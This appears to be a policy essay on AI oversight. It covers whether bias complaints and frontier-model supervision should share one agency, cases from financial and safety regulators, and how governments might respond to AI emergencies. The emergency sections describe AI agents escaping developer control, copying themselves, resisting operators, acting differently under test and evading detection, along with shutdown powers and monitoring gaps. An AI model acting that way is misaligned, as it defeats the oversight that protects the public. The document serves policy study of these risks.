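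A larger bonus makes this worse. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who needs both tasks may do best to pay a fixed salary, provided that employees will do a reasonable amount of each task anyway. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid by test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

An agency can easily count the AI complaints it receives and resolves. When no catastrophe happens, it can't tell whether its officials prevented one or none was going to happen. Few civil servants earn bonuses, so the model does not apply literally to individual investigators. It fits the head of the agency better, because she has to defend her budget to legislators who will ask about the backlog of complaints and have no comparable figure for catastrophes prevented.

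The prediction depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If one task makes the other easier, rewarding the first helps both. For example, a complaint about a chatbot can reveal a new way around a model's safeguards.

Complaints can also be rare. New York City has required bias audits of certain hiring software since 2023. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. They also found that most of their test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place, so the low figure is weak evidence of how often the software discriminates. An office with two complaints would have little need to borrow frontier specialists, but a better helpline could quickly bring in enough complaints to change that.

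Holmström and Milgrom also recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another, so that an employer can reward the measurable work without harming the rest. This favours separate teams for complaints and frontier supervision, but they can share an agency unless its head can't be trusted to leave them alone.

### The Financial Services Authority

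British financial regulation provides the closest test. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) handled both prudential supervision (checking that a bank can survive losses) and conduct regulation (checking that it treats customers fairly) for most of the industry. Customers complain about bad treatment every day, whereas large banks rarely collapse.

In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets. It was the first run on a British bank in well over a century. The FSA's own review, published in March 2008, found that its supervision of the bank was below an acceptable standard. Too few people supervised the bank, three heads of department had been responsible for it in less than three years, and managers had not properly checked the supervisors' work.

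The *Turner Review* (2009), by the FSA's chairman Adair Turner, concluded that, with hindsight, the authority had leaned too far towards conduct regulation. The FSA's 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland found that only one of the 61 major topics the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned prudential risks at banks.

This is what the multitask model predicts. But Turner also blamed a belief, then common among politicians and regulators, that markets were self-correcting and that a bank's managers were the best judges of its risks. A purely prudential regulator with the same belief might also have missed the problems at Northern Rock. The Netherlands split prudential and conduct supervision between two bodies in 2002, but in 2008 it still had to nationalise one large bank and put €10 billion into another.

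The FSA's emphasis on conduct didn't protect customers very well either. For years banks sold payment protection insurance with loans, often to people who could never have claimed on it, and eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation. So the FSA is good evidence that everyday work can take up a joint regulator's attention, but weaker evidence that a separate prudential regulator would have prevented the failures.

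Parliament split the FSA in 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, now part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority protects customers and regulates markets. The National Audit Office found in 2014 that the two together cost more than the FSA had, although some of the increase presumably paid for closer supervision. Banks now answer to two regulators with two rulebooks, and the law requires the regulators to coordinate.

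The two regulators need to coordinate because some problems fall under both. A bank that cheats enough customers may owe so much compensation that it becomes financially unsound. AI supervision would have similar cases, such as a faulty update that makes a general-purpose model worse in several ways at once.

### Other agencies with several purposes

Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) applies the same reasoning to American environmental agencies. He argues that an agency with several goals tends to neglect those that are hard to measure and conflict with its main one. The Forest Service, for example, could count the timber it sold much more easily than measure the condition of wildlife. Biber doubts that splitting an agency solves the problem, because the conflict then continues between two agencies. He is more hopeful about giving an outside agency a formal say in decisions that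 affect the neglected goal.

Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) compares US federal agencies using the performance ratings that the White House gave their programmes in the 2000s. On average, regulators that also had non-regulatory work scored worse than agencies with only one kind of job. But the ratings were partly political, and agencies with several purposes may have harder jobs.

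Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated their safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, critics blamed this combination of roles, and the government broke up the agency. Carrigan puts more weight on the politicians and voters who had wanted more domestic oil. If he is right, a separate safety agency would have faced much the same pressure.

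An office for bias complaints and frontier AI would have a milder conflict than this, since both of its jobs would be regulatory. Neither job would bring in money by letting companies take more risk. Carrigan's average therefore probably overstates the danger of combining them.

Agencies sometimes neglect common harms in favor of rare ones. The US Federal Reserve had the power from 1994 to write rules against abusive mortgages for all lenders, but it didn't issue broad rules until July 2008. Its leaders put monetary policy and the safety of banks ahead of protecting ordinary borrowers. In 2010 Congress gave consumer protection to a new agency. After 2001, American emergency management similarly put terrorism ahead of storms and earthquakes. The UK's AI institute has dropped bias from its remit but still covers weapons.

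The multitask model can fit these cases if "reward" includes prestige and political attention as well as countable results, but then it no longer predicts that a joint AI office will put complaints first. In late 2026, after a summer of escaped AI agents, such an office might well neglect bias complaints from rejected job applicants.

Some combined regulators have done well. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The government's energy department had been responsible for both offshore safety and encouraging oil production. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended giving safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which also dealt with falls, machinery and other ordinary dangers in workplaces across Britain. He wanted the executive to have a separate division for offshore safety, with its own specialist inspectors.

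No British oil platform has had a disaster on that scale since. Companies also had to start writing a safety case for each installation, and engineering improved, so the change of regulator does not fully explain this record. Still, one body handled everyday injuries and potential catastrophes for decades without obviously failing at either. It used a separate team inside a larger organisation, as Holmström and Milgrom's work on jobs would suggest.

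### New York's two AI offices

New York has put its main frontier AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026 to enforce a group of AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). Its proposed remit also covered online safety, social media and algorithmic pricing (companies' use of software to set prices), according to the National Law Review.

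New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, sets up its own office in the same department. The office reports to the department's superintendent and can write rules, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. It must let developers and the public report critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. DIGIT has taken on this work.

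On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a second body, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes how the two divide responsibilities under the RAISE Act. DIGIT registers large developers, receives incident reports and can fine companies for certain violations, such as failing to pay their share of oversight costs. James's office can sue large developers that fail to report or make false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

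| | DIGIT | ASSET |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Department of Financial Services | Attorney General's Economic Justice Division |
| Frontier work | Registration, incident reports, rules, some fines | Lawsuits against large developers |
| Everyday work | Online safety, social media and algorithmic pricing, as first proposed | Scams, privacy, unsafe chatbots, abusive intimate images |
| Staffing | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Leader named in November 2026, hiring under way |

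DIGIT's first full-time employee was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the governor introduced him on September 21, just over three months before the law takes effect. ASSET's leader, Cristy Phillips, comes from the Economic Justice Division itself. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the office is still building her team.

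The Department of Financial Services also has an everyday AI duty. In 2024 it issued guidance on insurers' use of AI to decide whom to insure and how much to charge. It expects insurers to test whether their models unfairly disadvantage people of a particular race, sex or other protected group. One part of the department therefore polices biased premiums, while another will take reports of escaped AI agents. A person rejected by a hiring tool would have to complain elsewhere.

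In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Kaitlin Asrow (2026), who heads the department, describes a single online portal through which consumers file certain complaints, insurers submit documents and examiners inspect banks. The portal gives some idea of what the department's parts could share. The department has built a specialist team for a new technology before. While Asrow ran its research and innovation division, the team that regulates virtual currency tripled in size, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions.

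This is encouraging, but fines and guidance are outputs that a department can count. If developers mostly obey the law, DIGIT will have few fines to report.

Complaints seem unlikely to drain DIGIT of its staff, because the department is so much larger. A state budget proposal of early 2025 gave the department a workforce of 1,441, according to *Department of Financial Services* (2025), a summary by the public employees' union PEF. Even if DIGIT grew to 20 people, that would be only about 1.4% of the department's workforce, so a superintendent facing a surge of insurance complaints would gain little by taking its staff. She might, however, forget about it. Asrow told legislators that her priorities were affordability, innovation and stability, and she introduced DIGIT in a short passage about protecting consumers online. She also called it a "stand-alone office", which should help.

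ASSET is much closer to the invented example, because one small team will handle scams and privacy as well as the RAISE Act. Investment scams that use a celebrity's cloned voice produce victims, headlines and settlements. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, and years may pass before one commits a violation worth suing over. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) lists the unit's subjects as data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, and does not mention frontier developers. One weekly summary proves little, but James will need to make sure that somebody in the unit still understands frontier models in 2030.

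*New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026) reports that a state university centre, separate from both offices, will test frontier systems independently. Dividing the work among three bodies protects each job from the others, but an incident report, the evidence to test it and the power to sue over it may each be held by a different body. The unit's lawyers may have to ask DIGIT for the report and the university for an engineer before they can judge whether a developer broke the law.

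### The European Union's division of supervision

The European Union separates the work more clearly. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise high-risk systems such as hiring software. When a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system in its financial services, the national financial supervisor is normally responsible, much as in New York.

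The AI Act also connects the national and EU levels. For example, a national authority may be investigating a hiring tool built on another company's general-purpose model. If the developer will not share information about the model, the authority can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply what it has within 30 days. If the same company developed both the model and the tool, the AI Office can supervise the tool.

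This arrangement lets bias investigators use frontier expertise without taking the experts away from other work. A thirty-day delay is tolerable in a bias case but would be far too long if the authority had come across signs of an escaped agent. The authorities therefore need a faster way to pass on urgent warnings.

The main drawback is duplication, because each of the 27 member states needs people who understand both AI and discrimination. Small countries will struggle to find them. The law requires governments to give their authorities enough staff and money, but it sets no specific amount. Nobody knows how well the division works, since the duties for hiring software do not apply yet.

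The AI Office has a conflict of its own. In 2025 the Commission said it had more than 125 staff, but many of them promoted AI research and adoption instead of supervising models. Combining promotion with supervision is closer to Carrigan's multi-purpose regulators than merging bias and frontier supervision would be. An EU government worried about diluted attention should probably look at that combination first.

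### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's emergency agency had found that the break-in was not reportable under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Bonta sued under laws that apply to any business. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to act against a public nuisance.

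A public nuisance is roughly something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, such as smoke from a factory. Bonta argues that OpenAI created one by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which put infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. He also argues that the company misled people about how carefully it tested its models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

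OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Courts have not settled how far nuisance law applies to software testing, so Bonta may lose.

The case shows how useful a capacity can be when using it doesn't deplete it. Legislators wrote both laws long before anyone had built a frontier model, and neither has SB 53's threshold for deaths or damage. An attorney general who pursues dishonest landlords and lenders could use the same powers against a company whose agents attacked another company. To that extent, the suit supports having a joint enforcer.

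But Bonta's office did not get the information it needed with these powers. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. When the state sued, four months after the break-in, it said its investigators still lacked details of the other incidents. If OpenAI had been required to report those incidents, the state would have had the details sooner than through subpoenas.

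The suit also takes staff time. The complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta, and a case against a company as rich as OpenAI could occupy them for years. Otherwise, they would presumably be pursuing consumer fraud.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This matters for the multitask model because a law requiring reports of such incidents would give frontier supervisors regular work that others could see and count, and would keep them in practice. Catastrophic risk is less visible than daily bias complaints partly because reporting rules exclude most near misses.

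Counting escapes would tempt officials to resolve many trivial ones quickly and put off the difficult one, but that would still be better than having no figures.

### Protecting the work on rare events

The simplest protection for a joint agency is to forbid managers to move its specialists to other work. In the invented example, the merged agency would keep all 40 frontier specialists and still need 20 fewer support posts. It would lose some flexibility, and a growing backlog of complaints would be embarrassing while frontier specialists seemed to have time to spare. An exception for emergencies would help, if the head of the agency had to announce each use and return the staff by a fixed date.

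The same safeguards should protect both complaint investigators and the frontier team, because a regulator can also neglect everyday harms, as the Federal Reserve did with mortgage borrowers.

If a ring-fence rests only on a management decision, later managers can remove it. In 2013 the Health and Safety Executive merged its offshore division into a broader energy division. Trade unions objected that this weakened Cullen's reforms. The specialists stayed, and no disaster followed, but a legislature that wanted the separation to last would still do better to write it into law.

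Separate reporting lines address neglect by the head of the agency. The head of the frontier team would report to the legislature or a governing board as well as to the agency's superintendent, so someone else would hear a warning even if the superintendent was overworked. DIGIT's mandatory annual reports on frontier safety are a modest version of this.

A separate reporting line may protect specialists from their own managers but not from more powerful people outside the agency. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked staff at CAISSI, the federal centre that tests AI models, to report to it informally, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. This raised concerns about the centre's independence.

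The third safeguard is a statutory minimum for rare-event work. FEMA's national response teams had dwindled by the time Katrina struck, which shows why even a separate team needs one. A law could set a minimum number of specialists and drills, and fund them with money that the agency's managers cannot redirect. New York already charges large developers for oversight. If that money were reserved for frontier work, the agency could not spend it on handling a rise in insurance complaints.

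A minimum number of specialists is easy to check but doesn't show whether they are any good. Unannounced drills would be a better test. An outside auditor could send the agency a realistic but fictional report of an escaped AI agent, then time how long it took to reach an engineer who understood it. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, this makes some of the unmeasured task measurable. Staff would probably become best at handling the kinds of incident that auditors invent, so the auditors would have to keep changing them.

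These safeguards suit a large state or country better than a small one. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a survey of state technology officials in which 75% named insufficient staffing as a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mostly oversee their own governments' use of AI, but a state that cannot staff that work is unlikely to build two teams of regulators. If it has six AI specialists, reserving three for frontier AI would make both teams too small. It would do better to keep all six on everyday harms and rely on a larger state for frontier supervision, using shared reports like those Narayan proposes.

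## Responding to an AI emergency

Even a regulator with well-protected frontier specialists could not handle an emergency alone. If criminals used AI to shut down hospitals in three cities, somebody would have to find beds for the patients, tell families where their relatives were, and restore power. General emergency agencies organise this kind of work after floods and earthquakes. They could do much of it in an AI crisis, though how much depends on what the AI system has done.

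Two scenarios show how much AI emergencies can vary. In an attack, criminals use an AI model to break into the computers of several hospitals and a power company, so operations stop and ambulances have to go elsewhere. In an escape, a model has copied itself from its developer's computers to machines in several countries and is running there without permission. It has not hurt anyone yet, and nobody knows what it will do.

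In the table, "existing" means emergency agencies could use a function much as it is. "Adapted" means they have the staff and procedures but need new contacts, criteria or advice. "New" means they would have to build or borrow the function. These ratings are judgements, since no country has been through either crisis.

| Function | Attack on hospitals and power | Model outside its developer's control |
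|---|---|---|
| Detection | Existing. Staff notice the failures at once. | New. Perhaps only the developer or a data centre can see it. |
| Alert | Existing. Emergency centres already call hospitals and utilities. | Adapted. The phone lines exist, but nobody has agreed when to use them. |
| Command | Adapted. AI developers have to join the usual agencies. | Adapted. The usual coordinators need technical advice from outside the developer. |
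| Containment | Adapted. Security teams isolate networks, and the developer closes the attackers' accounts. | New. Officials need powers over developers and data centres, and a way to check the result. |
| Public communication | Existing. People need to know which hospitals are open. | Adapted. The channels exist, but the advice does not. |
| Recovery | Existing. Engineers restore power and hospitals restore records. | Adapted. Repairs may not last while copies of the model are still running. |

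### Noticing the emergency and finding its cause

A nurse whose screen goes blank can tell that something is wrong without an AI specialist, but she can't tell who caused it. This uncertainty mattered a great deal in four exercises that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes how 11 to 14 people at a time played the US president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking control of factories.

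The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if an AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they asked for a way to trace such attacks quickly and to tell an accident from an intended attack.

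They also looked for steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. This is all-hazards reasoning, but the steps come from cyber defence, and a flood planner could add little to them. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. Exercises like these are also better at showing what people wish they had than at showing whether it would work.

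An AI's escape is much harder to notice because hospitals and power stations keep working. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found that detection depends on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and perhaps nobody monitors freely available models.

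In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already suggested ways for the US government to learn of an AI emergency sooner. In their loss-of-control scenario, some of the developer's employees are worried but don't know whom to call. The paper recommends regular interviews with developers' staff, inspectors stationed inside the companies, as at nuclear plants, and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. At that time, the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

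These measures would give emergency agencies something they lack. County emergency managers would already be familiar with several of the paper's other recommendations, such as drills, written plans and a clear division of duties between departments.

### Deciding when to raise the alarm

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. European officials faced the same problem in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without an agreed trigger, the officials spent time debating whether this was a national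 crisis or a serious but routine matter for the police and security agencies.

One possible trigger for an emergency response is the amount of damage. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort losses of control by severity and by persistence, which means how hard the harm is to stop. They borrow the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events, and call anything below it a "deviation". That threshold is useful for ranking events afterwards, but as a trigger it would have the same weakness as California's reporting law, because it would miss an escaped model that has not yet done any damage. Persistence would be a better trigger, since officials can ask, before anyone is hurt, whether the developer can still stop the model.

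A short calculation shows why waiting for damage is risky. Suppose that one copy of a model escapes and that the number of copies doubles every six hours. After *t* hours there are

2^(t ÷ 6)

copies, which makes 16 after one day and 256 after two. Nobody knows whether a real model would spread at this rate, or at all. But a deadline that is reasonable for most reports, such as the 48 hours that California's advisers now propose, could be too long for an escape of this kind.

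### Choosing who leads

Most governments would probably treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident. Australian analysts object to this in *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026). Australia's crisis framework assigns each hazard a lead minister and a plan, and it defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these, and the same may be true of a model that copies itself and resists its operator. Treating such a crisis as a cyber incident might put the wrong minister in charge, bring in the wrong people and trigger the wrong plan.

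American officials had started from a similar definition. The US cybersecurity agency held its first AI exercise with companies in June 2024. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise covered only incidents that threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of systems and information connected with it.

The objection holds for the chatbot but applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. A country's health department would lead the response to an epidemic however the crisis was labeled. The Hugging Face break-in was a cyber incident even though AI agents carried it out. The poor fit matters most when a model has escaped but has not yet broken into anything.

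The analysts are more persuasive about who would be missing from an emergency response. AI developers, data centre operators and safety institutes don't know Australia's emergency system, and the country's critical infrastructure law doesn't treat the computing behind frontier models as a distinct source of risk. The Strategist article proposes that the framework list AI incidents as a separate category, with a crisis plan setting out who may restrict a model, pause a service or isolate a system. In FEMA's terms, the proposal is for a hazard-specific annex, which would extend the all-hazards approach rather than replace it.

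China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas for monitoring and prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that Chinese law divides the response to every emergency into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, rescuing people and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied the same phases to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

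China also comes closest to treating everyday and catastrophic harms together. A recommended standard from April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and unfair commercial practices, and calls on companies to have ways to respond quickly to emergencies. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and security, and do much less to prevent catastrophes. They suggest adding frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to apply particular safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

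Such policies would help in the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. The policies would therefore add little once a model had escaped, and a place on the national list doesn't mean that China's rescue services could cope with an escaped model.

Command also depends on what the other organisations will do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that developers have written down what would make them stop releasing a model, but that each developer's triggers apply only within that company. A cloud provider or power company cannot know how the developer would respond in a crisis. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan in advance for a set of scenarios, stating what would make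 them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and contradictions, and a company that failed to act on its own plan could forfeit a bond. Emergency managers already write mutual aid agreements with their neighbours, but few have one with a data centre operator.

In the scenario used in the European exercises, the government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. Ministers also depended on the developer for information about the risk, even though it had a financial interest in how serious the risk appeared, a problem that flood agencies seldom face. The officials concluded that governments need their own technical experts, and that public funding and purchasing contracts could give them the right to more information.

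### The power to shut a model down

Much of the containment in an attack is ordinary cyber defence. Hospitals disconnect infected machines, and if the criminals are using a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can close their accounts. In the second half of the European exercises, a competitor let anyone download a model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so the government had no company it could ask to switch the model off.

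An AI's escape raises harder questions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers the most detailed framework for answering them. It separates cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they never could. Governments can plan a response to the first kind but have to prevent the second. The framework then divides the recoverable cases into accidental and adversarial loss of control.

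In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to defeat its operators. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for such cases, which stop the activity automatically and allow a quick restart, like trading halts on a stock exchange. In an adversarial loss of control, a model works against the people trying to stop it. Officials would need a series of increasingly drastic measures, each authorised in advance at a suitable level. The mildest are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The most extreme is shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, which Gruetzemacher would accept only to prevent an existential catastrophe.

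The framework also adds a step between containment and recovery, in which officials confirm that the threat is gone before they lift any restrictions. Firefighters similarly check for embers, but an AI system could actively evade detection.

Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification. An official who can't tell whether agents are malfunctioning or resisting would not know which set of measures to use, and RAND's players had this trouble. Circuit-breakers are the safer choice for now, because they are politically easy to adopt and companies can install them before anyone has settled that question.

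The more damage a shutdown does, the more certain officials will want to be before ordering one. If *p* is the probability that a model left running would cause a loss *L*, and a shutdown that reliably prevents this costs *C*, then they should order it when

p × L > C

Suppose the loss would be $20 billion, and switching off a widely used model would cost hospitals and businesses $2 billion. The shutdown is worth ordering if *p* exceeds 10%. If tested backups cut that cost to $500 million, the threshold would drop to 2.5%. This is why Gruetzemacher counts secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity as part of preparing for AI, since officials will more readily authorise a measure if people can survive its side effects.

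At a threshold of 2.5%, however, about 39 of every 40 shutdowns ordered right at the threshold would turn out to be unnecessary. Few elected officials could defend that record, even if every decision had been correct given what was known at the time.

California may soon have to choose such a threshold. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the governor's September order revived the "kill switch" idea from the bill he vetoed in 2024. The November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, and developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can shut those systems down. Governor-elect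 Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, and legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

Congress has similar proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their models and cut off dangerous users, and to report to the federal government when they do (Faegre Drinker, 2026). On November 19, three members of Congress published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

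Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the terms "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" don't specify what evidence officials should look for. It suggests that companies base their own alarms on observable events, such as a model acting outside its test environment. Legislators could tie emergency powers to similar events. They would also have to decide who can issue an emergency order outside office hours, and whether a company may appeal before obeying it or only afterward.

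A well-drafted power would work in an attack that relies on a developer's own computers, and in the first hours after an AI escapes. But a state order to a company does not affect copies on machines the company doesn't control, and it has no force abroad. Players in all four of RAND's American exercises therefore wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis. Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance so that governments do not have to negotiate from scratch. Foreign ministries do this work, so general emergency agencies have little to offer here.

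### Informing the public and recovering

Emergency agencies' press offices would be useful in both scenarios. The European officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more helpful than broad warnings or silence, which is roughly what a good flood warning provides. A hospital, for example, needs to know which software to disconnect.

Nobody has worked out what to tell the public if AI agents escape. In RAND's exercises, some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others replied that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. In one exercise, players noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, so officials might need another way to reach one another. Emergency managers already have experience with phone outages caused by storms.

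AI changes recovery less than the other functions of emergency response. Doctors can work from paper records and engineers can restart a power grid in much the same way whether or not the attackers used AI. Many of RAND's players asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, which would be just as useful after an earthquake. But if a model has escaped, the order of work changes, because restored computers could be lost again if copies of the model are still active.

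### Where responders would get their practice

An office that handles everyday AI harms would get little practice for an AI emergency. Its investigators rarely have to work without the developer's help, and they can take months to review hiring records, while emergency responders have hours. Discrimination cases also don't teach investigators how to isolate a hospital's network or move 200 patients.

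Security agencies practise the first of these whenever criminals attack a hospital, and emergency managers practise the second whenever a hospital is flooded by a river. This work also keeps both used to night calls and to deciding with poor information. Mengesha doubts that AI institutions can learn by doing as earlier ones did, because the harm may be too great and the time too short. That is true of the worst cases, but people survived the smaller intrusions of 2026 and could study them. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, changed how it monitors tests after its own incident.

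So sharing is still worthwhile, but the best partners for an AI emergency team are cybersecurity agencies, hospitals, power companies, disaster managers and the institutes that test frontier models. Under the shared-capacity argument, the team would instead be paired with the people who handle complaints about bias. California has made a sensible start by sending its frontier incident reports to Cal OES. State law already requires that agency to analyse generative AI's threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties, according to a bill summary on the legislation-tracking site LegiPlex. In August the Governor of California (2026) also pointed to an updated state cybersecurity plan that prepares agencies for AI-enabled attacks.

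These partners would still have to rehearse the unfamiliar parts together. The RAND exercises lasted about two hours and involved advisers and ministers, so they tested decisions more than the ability to carry them out. A more demanding drill would have a developer actually switch off a model while a hospital that uses it tried to keep treating patients. The organisers would learn how long the order took to arrive and what else stopped working.

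Officials who handle everyday AI harms could provide a list for emergency drills showing which general-purpose model is behind each hiring tool, chatbot or medical product. They need this list to investigate complaints, and an emergency team about to shut down a model needs it to see who will lose a service and whom to warn first.
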